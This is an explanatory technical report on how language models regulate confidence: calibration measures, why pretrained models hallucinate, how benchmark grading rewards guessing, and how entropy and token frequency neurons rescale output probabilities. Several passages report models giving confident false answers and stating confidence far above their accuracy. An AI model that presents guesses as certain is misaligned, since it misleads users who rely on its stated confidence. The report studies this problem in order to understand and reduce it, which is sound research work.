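# Confidence-regulating neurons in language models, calibration and hallucination

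## What do calibration, confidence and hallucination mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next token from those probabilities. Confidence-regulating neurons are single units in the network's last layer that make the probabilities more concentrated or more spread out, with little effect on which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes them in open models of up to 7 billion parameters and proposes that they help keep a model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Language models also give false answers in a confident tone, which raises the practical question of whether turning these neurons up or down would reduce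 such answers.

That depends a good deal on what "confidence" means. Researchers use the word for at least three quantities, and the three often disagree.

### From the residual stream to a probability

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes a prompt such as "The capital of France is" by keeping a vector of numbers at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are the neurons this report discusses. After the last layer has added its output, the vector at "is" contains everything the model will use to choose the next token.

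The next operation is normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean m(x) of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama and Gemma models use RMSNorm instead, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Either way the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a component that adds enough length to the vector shrinks the contribution of everything else in it. (Entropy neurons, one of the two kinds of confidence-regulating neuron, work mainly through that divisor.)

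The unembedding matrix then turns the normalized vector into one raw score per token, called a logit. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Last comes the softmax, which converts logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens mattered and their logits were 4, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If all three logits are halved, the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order is the same, so a program that always takes the top token would print the same word, but the model is much less sure of it. Entropy, defined as −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has an equal share. Halving the logits raises it from 0.76 to 1.31 bits.

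### Three things called confidence

**Token-level confidence** is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens it produces. For a one-token answer, this is a single number. For a longer answer, it depends on how the token probabilities are combined. If three tokens have a probability of 90% each, multiplying gives 73%, while averaging gives 90%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists four versions in use, from the probability of a single token to several ways of scoring a whole sequence.

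Researchers measure **answer-level confidence** by asking a model the same question several times with random sampling and counting how often the answers agree. They usually group the answers by meaning first, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The entropy over those groups is called "semantic entropy", a measure common in the literature.

**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is: a percentage, or a phrase such as "fairly confident".

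One example shows how these can differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. All three answers differed, yet each was given without a hedge. This suggests that the model had spread its probability thinly over many dates, so that token-level confidence in the digits was low. The hyphen between day and month would have been close to certain, so an average over all the tokens would have hidden part of the doubt. If a user had then asked for a percentage, nothing in the architecture would have prevented the model from answering "95%".

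Agreement can also fail in the opposite direction. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. Four of one model's nine errors, and two of the other's eight, matched all three extra answers. The counts are tiny, but they show that a model can be consistently wrong.

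On larger sets of questions, the gaps are wide, at least in smaller models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated and token-level confidence on the same items and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. Stated confidence was also 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the confidence they reported as a number conflicted with their choices to pass. Out of 15,000 numerical reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher. On more than a quarter of those same questions, the model chose to pass when passing lost no points and a wrong answer lost two.

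Stated confidence can still be useful. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, it separated right answers from wrong ones far better than agreement did. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites earlier comparisons with conflicting results about which signal is better, and reports that the ranking can change with the measuring procedure even when the answers stay fixed. So a claim that "the model is overconfident" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured and how.

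*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one hybrid method, which prompts the model to write its confidence as a decimal and then averages the ten possible digits after "0.", weighting each by its probability. This method uses the token probabilities of the stated confidence, not the probability of the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

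A confidence signal is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model falls short. It sorts N answers into bins B of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

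$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Researchers choose the number of bins, and their choice can change the ECE. One signal in the Qwen2.5 study had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't use bins. Lower is better for both measures.

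Discrimination, a separate property, is the extent to which a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the AUROC as how often you would win if you drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had higher confidence. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

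A model that gets 20 out of 100 questions right and assigns 20% confidence to every answer has an ECE of exactly 0, because all the answers fall in one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 20%. Its Brier score is 0.20 × 0.8² + 0.80 × 0.2² = 0.16. But its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to trust, because it is the same for every answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this case.

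A second model is also right 20 times in 100, but it gives 90% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. Its ECE is high, at 0.42, and its Brier score of 0.202 is worse than the first model's. But discarding answers below 90% would remove all its mistakes. Its confidence scores could also be corrected easily by remapping them to new values in the same order. Remapping can't help the first model, because its scores don't rank right answers above wrong ones.

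The Brier score equals reliability (the squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far accuracy varies between confidence levels) plus a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. At 20% accuracy, this last term is 0.16. The constant model therefore scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and the second model scores 0.202 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.202.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in real data. They compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a classifier applied to the model's internal activations on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. The last row below is calculated for a hypothetical model that always states 28% confidence.

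| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence does best on ECE but falls behind on every other metric, because recalibration moved its values from near the maximum to a narrow range around the average accuracy. Without recalibration, ECE can be high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports an ECE of 0.50 for token-level confidence and 0.78 for stated confidence in Gemma-3-4B, which answered 16% of its questions correctly.

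The simplest way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. It doesn't change the predicted class, so it doesn't affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Entropy neurons seem to be a learned version of temperature scaling that the network can apply more strongly to some tokens than to others.

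(A warning about vocabulary: Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use "entropy calibration" for something else, namely whether the entropy of a model's generated text matches its average loss on human text.)

### Hallucination, and why calibration does not prevent it

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. A confident hallucination is one that comes with high confidence, and the kind of confidence matters here too. The three birthdays above were stated in a confident tone but almost certainly without high confidence at the token level. Some papers, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, reserve "confabulation" for cases like that, where repeated samples give incompatible answers. The unanimous trivia errors belong to another class, and a method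 that detects one class may well miss the other.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated base model, one that has only been pre-trained on text, will hallucinate. Suppose the training text doesn't include a person's birthday but has many sentences in which a name and "was born on" are followed by a date. The model learns that a date comes next but has no basis for preferring a particular one. If it is calibrated, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so the date it outputs will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

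The formal version compares generating text with a classification task: given a response, decide whether it is valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if one accepts a response whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors and V the set of valid responses. The theorem then says

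$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

For birthdays the middle term is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted responses and the total the training text gives them. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those responses up or down would reduce the training loss. So where the facts follow no pattern and the classifier must fail, the generator must fail too.

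For such facts, the result gives a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also discuss the rule's limits in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version. The rule isn't useful for country capitals, which recur constantly and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, since publications tend to be mentioned many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that models invent these references because the network is a poor way of storing the information.

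Two limits on the theorem matter for what follows. It covers base models, and a model that answers "I don't know" to everything escapes it, at the price of a large δ. And δ concerns the match between a model and its training text, which is not the same as the match between confidence and correctness. A model that abstains when unsure would be miscalibrated in the first sense and could still have an ECE of zero on the questions it answers. (GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but that is a measurement of the second sort.)

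According to both versions of the paper, hallucinations survive the later training that is supposed to remove them because of how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% compared with 22%, but it got 75% of the questions wrong. The newer model got 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of them.

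The proposed fix is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t; at t = 75% the penalty is 3. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score (GPT-5 went from 0.49 to 0.42). With one point off for each error, it raised every score (GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28). At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering. This is good evidence that accuracy grading makes a useful safeguard look bad, and that strong models of late 2025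 were overconfident. An experiment on already trained models cannot settle whether grading is the main reason that hallucinations persist.

### How researchers find out what a component does

The measurements so far don't identify which part of the network produces the confidence. To find out, researchers change activations inside the network and observe the effect on the output. In an ablation, they replace a component's activation, usually with its average over many texts. In activation patching, they save an activation from one run and insert it into another. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, that activation carried some of the difference between them. In activation steering, they add or subtract a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs, such as the average difference between its activations on confident and on hesitant answers.

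A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, without changing them, and learns to predict some label, such as whether the coming answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that later layers use it or that the model computed it, since it may come directly from the words of the input. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On questions about popular subjects, a probe on the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.86, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.88, so the probe's score is not good evidence of early self-knowledge. On grade-school arithmetic, the word-based classifier was near chance (0.52) while a probe about 60% of the way through the same model reached 0.72, so in that case the network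 had probably computed something. Researchers can test whether the model uses that information by changing the direction the probe found, through ablation, patching or steering, and checking whether the model's confidence changes too.

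## How do entropy neurons and token frequency neurons change confidence?

Researchers first noticed entropy neurons because of their weights. Every neuron in an MLP has input weights, which determine how strongly it activates at a given token, and output weights, which form a vector the same size as the residual stream. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A few neurons in the last layer have large output weights but barely change any logits. This is surprising because only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix come after that layer, so large output weights should change some logits a lot.

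Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found such neurons while building a tool that draws GPT-2's computation as a graph. On 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights that favored no particular tokens. When converted into a distribution over the vocabulary, the weights were closer to uniform than those of other neurons. Katz and Belinkov called them "regularization neurons" and suggested that they add something like a constant bias, but ran no interventions to test this.

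In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of neuron in a different way, by examining neurons with large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights presumably lowers the loss by enough to offset the penalty. In a replica of GPT-2 Medium, most of the neurons with the largest weights just activated at the start of a text. But neuron 945 in the last layer, which had the 15th largest weights, had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. The researchers fixed its activation at higher and higher values and, for comparison, did the same for 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. As neuron 945's activation rose, the divisor in the final LayerNorm and the entropy of the output both rose steeply, while the rank of the true next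 token hardly changed. They compared this effect to raising the sampling temperature and named neuron 945 an entropy neuron.

That did not explain how such a large vector could be added just before the output yet barely change the individual logits. Stolfo and colleagues found the explanation in the unembedding matrix.

### Directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores

The usual way to find candidates is a measure called LogitVar. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$, and a neuron's direct push on that token's logit is the dot product of $u_t$ with the neuron's output weights. LogitVar divides out the lengths of both vectors and takes the variance over the vocabulary:

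$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\mathrm{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_{t}\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{out}}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\mathrm{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

Variance is the right measure because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If a neuron raised all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits by 3, the factor $e^3$ would appear in the numerator and every term of the denominator, and would cancel. A low LogitVar therefore means that the neuron's direct effect is to change nearly every token's logit by about the same amount, which may be zero. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues plotted LogitVar against the length of the output weights for every neuron in the last layer and picked out six with a low variance and a substantial length.

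To see where these neurons point, they used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate input directions and gives the strength with which the matrix passes each one on:

$$W_U = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W_U\,x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i'$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each $u_i'$ is the matching pattern across the logits, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is how strongly a component along $v_i$ produces that pattern. A component of length 10 along $v_i$ changes the logits by a vector of length 50 if $\sigma_i$ is 5, but by one of length 0.1 if $\sigma_i$ is 0.01.

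The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions make up the effective null space (in a true null space, the values would be exactly zero). The matrix's shape doesn't require this. It maps 768 numbers to 50,257, so all 768 directions could affect the logits, and giving up a dozen slightly reduces the model's capacity to tell tokens apart. All six entropy neurons point almost entirely into those few directions.

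The fraction of a neuron's length that lies in the effective null space is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\mathrm{out}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\mathrm{out}}\rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the bottom $k$ singular directions. Stolfo and colleagues set $k$ to 12 for GPT-2 Small and 40 for Llama 2 7B, which is roughly 1% of the width of each model's residual stream, or slightly more. A vector pointing in a random direction in GPT-2 Small would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125, so a value near 1 is very unlikely to be an accident. But ρ is a ratio of lengths, and lengths in perpendicular directions combine by Pythagoras. A neuron with a ρ of 0.9 still has √(1 − 0.81), or 44%, of its length outside the null space, where it can affect individual logits.

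Entropy neurons aren't the only components that use these directions. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the bottom 5% of singular directions in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and called them "dark" because the common method of projecting activations onto the vocabulary doesn't detect them. These directions mostly served attention sinks, although the original hypothesis was that a model might use them to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention even when it has nothing useful to copy, and it usually puts the surplus on the first token of the text. In Llama 2 13B, an early MLP adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector at that token, which marks it as the place for surplus attention. The model's loss rose steeply when Cancedda removed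 the dark directions from the first token alone, but not when he swapped them between texts at all later positions.

The null space has at least two uses: attention relies on it at the first token through most of the network, and entropy neurons use it in the last layer at every token. Erasing it throughout a model to switch off entropy neurons would also break the model's attention, so ablating the neurons one by one is a cleaner experiment.

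### From a longer vector to smaller logits

A vector in the null space does not affect the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream longer, and the normalization divides by a quantity proportional to that length. Suppose that before the neuron acts, the residual stream (with its mean subtracted) has a length of 10 and is perpendicular to the null space. The neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 in the null space, so the new length is √(100 + 56.25) = 12.5. The normalization now divides by 1.25 times as much as before. This shrinks the original part of the residual stream by a factor of 1.25. The logits depend only on that part, so they shrink by the same factor.

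Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Dividing these by 1.25 gives 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The table shows the effect, with entropy and loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Log loss, which pre-training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token.

| | Before | After dividing by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 |
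| Probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.805, 0.162, 0.033 |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Log loss if the first token is right | 0.143 | 0.217 |
| Log loss if the third token is right | 4.143 | 3.417 |

If the model's favorite is right, the neuron costs 0.074 nats. If the least likely token is right, the neuron saves 0.726, nearly ten times as much. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is wrong. If the right answer were always either the first or the third token, the smaller logits would give a lower average loss as soon as the third was right more than about 9% of the time. The original probabilities put it at less than 2%. A model that is overconfident to this degree gains from the neuron, and a well-calibrated one loses. Gurnee and colleagues saw both outcomes when they raised the activation of neuron 945: the loss went up or down depending on whether the model had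 been under- or overconfident. (The next section covers the evidence that these neurons limit losses on ordinary text.)

The length doesn't always grow. If $x$ is the mean-subtracted residual stream, $w$ is the neuron's output vector and $a$ is its activation, then

$$\lVert x + a\,w\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2a\,(x\cdot w) + a^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The middle term was zero in the example, but it is negative if the residual stream already has a component pointing opposite to the neuron's output. A moderate activation then shortens the residual stream vector, so the divisor falls and the logits grow. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in the second-to-last layer, neuron 2882, whose output vector points almost exactly opposite to that of neuron 945 (their cosine is −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. They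 found a more striking pair in a replica of GPT-2 Small, and suggested that models may keep one or more "global uncertainty directions" and that components can push in either direction along them.

They also found that raising the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which they took as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complex. The middle term in the formula could produce this behavior on texts where earlier components have already pushed in the opposite direction, but they did not test this explanation.

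### Why the top token usually stays the same

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order: if one logit is larger than another, it is still larger after the division. The gaps between them shrink, though, and with them the odds. In the example, the first token starts out e², or 7.4, times as likely as the second. After the division it is e^1.6, or 5.0, times as likely. For a divisor $s$, the general rule is

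$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/s}$$

so the odds move towards 1 but never cross it. Sampling at a temperature of 1.25 would change the probabilities in the same way.

In real models, the neurons come close to this ideal. Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B over 4,000 tokens and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the most likely token changed. The neurons whose effect depended on the normalization formed a distinct group, and ablating them changed the entropy a lot but rarely changed the most likely token.

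The order can still change for two reasons. First, part of each neuron's vector lies outside the null space, and that part changes the logits of some tokens more than others. Second, in models with a full LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, LayerNorm adds a learned shift β after dividing. The part of the logits that comes from β doesn't shrink with the rest, so it gains relative weight when the divisor grows. Llama models have no such shift. Either effect can swap two tokens that are almost tied.

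*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ablating entropy neurons changes a model's answer. Each prompt makes a statement that contradicts what the model learned in training, then repeats the statement without its last word. The model continues with its most likely token. One prompt says that Google made the operating system Mac OS X Panther. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, normally continues this prompt with "Apple", but it copied "Google" from the prompt when 12 entropy neurons were ablated.

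Such switches were rare. Of the answers that Phi-1.5 had originally given from its training, the ablation turned 0.4% into copies from the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random sets of 12 other neurons. The difference was larger among answers that had matched neither source, where 2.5% became copies, compared with 0.3% for random sets. In Llama-3-8B, the ablation turned 6.2% of such answers into copies.

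Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. Their results also roughly bound how far the neurons depart from pure scaling. The models always chose the top token, so pure scaling couldn't have changed any answer. Every switch must therefore come from the part of the neurons' effect that differs between tokens. For Phi-1.5 on these prompts, that part decided the answer in a few percent of cases at most. The prompts set two specific answers against each other, which probably produces more near-ties than ordinary text does.

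### How much of the effect runs through the normalization

The argument so far rests mainly on the neurons' weights. To test it on the model's behavior, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalization's divisor frozen at its original value. If $x$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\bar n_i$ is its average, the ablated residual stream is

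$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_{\mathrm{out}}^{(i)}$$

The total effect is the average absolute change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the model runs on $x^{-i}$:

$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\bigr) - \mathcal{L}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i})\bigr)\Bigr|$$

The direct effect, DE, has the same formula, except that $\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i})$ divides by the standard deviation of $x$ where it would normally use that of $x^{-i}$. The neuron can then still push individual logits, but it can't change the scale of all of them. The share of the effect that depends on the scale is

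$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}(i)}{\mathrm{TE}(i)}$$

If ablating a neuron changed the loss by 0.010 nats on average, and by only 0.002 with the divisor frozen, the share would be 80%. The share can also be negative, because the two routes can work against each other and the direct effect may then exceed the total. Since the measure uses absolute changes, it shows how much a neuron affects the loss but not whether the neuron helps. Stolfo and colleagues wanted neurons that do little besides change the divisor. They preferred this measure to measuring the normalization route on its own because any neuron with a large output vector changes the divisor somewhat, even one that mainly promotes a particular word.

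On 25,600 tokens of web text, 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 Small had total and direct effects of about the same size. The six entropy neurons had total effects much larger than their direct effects, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect passing through the normalization.

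A separate group has since tested the mechanism by removing the normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation in each of GPT-2's LayerNorms with a fixed number. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals, but the length of the residual stream no longer affects the scale of the logits. If entropy neurons work by changing the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, they should stop working in these models.

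In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss. In the version with fixed divisors, the same neurons still had the characteristic weights, but ablating them made no difference. Baroni and colleagues also trained a control model for just as long with its LayerNorms intact, and the neurons' effect shrank considerably but didn't disappear. So some of the decline probably came from the extra training, and removing the normalization accounts for the rest. These results strongly support the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, although the researchers haven't yet extended the method to newer model families.

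The same experiments help explain why researchers overlooked the mechanism for some time. A standard tool, direct logit attribution, estimates a component's influence by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix and treating the divisor as fixed, so it assigns an entropy neuron almost no influence. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the real effect of removing each attention head's output at the end of GPT-2 Small, and found that it was off by 49% of the effect's size on average. Components other than entropy neurons evidently change the scale of the logits too, but entropy neurons are unusual in doing little else.

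### Differences between model families

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In each model they found some last-layer neurons that point mostly into the effective null space. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of these neurons' effect runs through the normalization, but in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, only 30 to 40% does. Most of their effect there remains when the normalization's divisor is frozen, so they also act as ordinary neurons that favor some tokens over others, and a pure change of scale describes them less well.

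The type of normalization can't explain the split, because Llama 2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm and fall on opposite sides. Size alone can't explain it either, because GPT-2 Small is on one side and the larger Pythia 1B is on the other. Stolfo and colleagues suspect differences in architecture and training settings, and they examined one of these settings, dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries of a model's activations to zero at each training step, which encourages the model to store information redundantly. Redundancy in the residual stream could leave some directions without any unique information, and so create a null space.

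Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix of the version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. So dropout seems to enlarge the effective null space, at least in one small model. Because the comparison covered only the unembedding matrix, it doesn't establish that the version with dropout has more or stronger entropy neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues note that models trained without dropout may also have them.

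Entropy neurons are harder to define in newer models. Tighidet and colleagues identified them in Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but in Llama-3-8B the neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ have smaller output weights than the rest of the layer. The researchers therefore stopped requiring large weights and selected neurons by direction alone. This is a reasonable search method, but it removes one reason to think the neurons matter, which was that training had kept their weights large despite the penalty on large weights. The small weights also raise a question about the mechanism, because a neuron lengthens the residual stream by its activation times the length of its output weights, so one with small weights needs large activations to change the divisor.

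The ablation results also vary between models. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, removing the entropy neurons changed whether the model answered from its training or the prompt more often than removing a random set of neurons did, for about 99% of the random sets. For Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 91% and 92.5%, which is weaker evidence that removing entropy neurons has a special effect.

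The models in these studies range from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and the most recent, Llama-3-8B, was released in 2024. It is unknown whether the largest current models have such neurons.

### Token frequency neurons

Shrinking the logits lowers a model's confidence, but it has a drawback. In the extreme, in a model without the shift β, it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is a very poor prediction of text. A model with no information about the context would do much better to predict each token in proportion to how common it is, giving a comma or "the" a substantial probability and an obscure surname almost none. Researchers call this distribution the unigram distribution, or token frequency distribution.

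Stolfo and colleagues checked whether models fall back on it when they are uncertain. They used Pythia 410M because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count exactly how often each token occurs. As a measure of distance they took the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the token frequency distribution to the model's output, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart:

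$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{freq}}\,\Vert\,P_{\mathrm{model}}) = \sum_i p_{\mathrm{freq},i}\,\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{freq},i}}{p_{\mathrm{model},i}}$$

Across 10,000 tokens, the model's predictions tended to be closer to plain token frequencies when the entropy of those predictions was higher, meaning the model was less confident.

A component could control this by moving the logits along a single direction. Subtracting the mean from the log-frequencies of all the tokens gives that direction:

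$$v_{\mathrm{freq},i} = \ln p_{\mathrm{freq},i} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \ln p_{\mathrm{freq},j}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Adding α times this vector to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency raised to the power α, after which the softmax rescales everything to sum to one:

$$p_i' \;\propto\; p_i\,\bigl(p_{\mathrm{freq},i}\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

A positive α therefore favors common tokens and a negative α favors rare ones. If all the logits start equal, an α of 1 reproduces the token frequency distribution exactly.

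To find neurons that use this direction, Stolfo and colleagues adapted the test that they had used for entropy neurons. They ablated each last-layer neuron, then restored the component of the logits along $v_{\mathrm{freq}}$ to its value before the ablation. With $l$ for the original logits and $l^{-i}$ for the logits after ablation, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde{l}^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{l\cdot v_{\mathrm{freq}} - l^{-i}\cdot v_{\mathrm{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\mathrm{freq}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\mathrm{freq}}$$

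If the correction removes much of the ablation's effect on the loss, the neuron was acting largely through token frequency. Pythia 410M has some neurons like this, and ablating them changed the distance between the output and the token frequency distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did.

Token frequency neurons change the logits directly, so they don't need a null space or the normalization. They may not need large weights either. In the Llama 2 models, Cancedda found that one singular value of the unembedding matrix is far larger than all the others, and that its direction closely follows token frequency. If the same is true in Pythia, which he didn't study, a small vector along that direction would change the logits a lot. Entropy neurons have to rely on the directions with the smallest singular values, where even a large vector barely changes the logits.

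Token frequency neurons also differ from entropy neurons in that they can change the ranking of tokens. They shift the logits of common and rare tokens by different amounts, so a large enough shift can make a different token the most likely.

The clearest example is neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. On tokens that the model predicts correctly, the neuron raises the entropy and brings the output closer to the token frequency distribution. Unexpectedly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because its output weights point against the frequency direction. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron the model would on average predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them moves the output towards the true frequencies.

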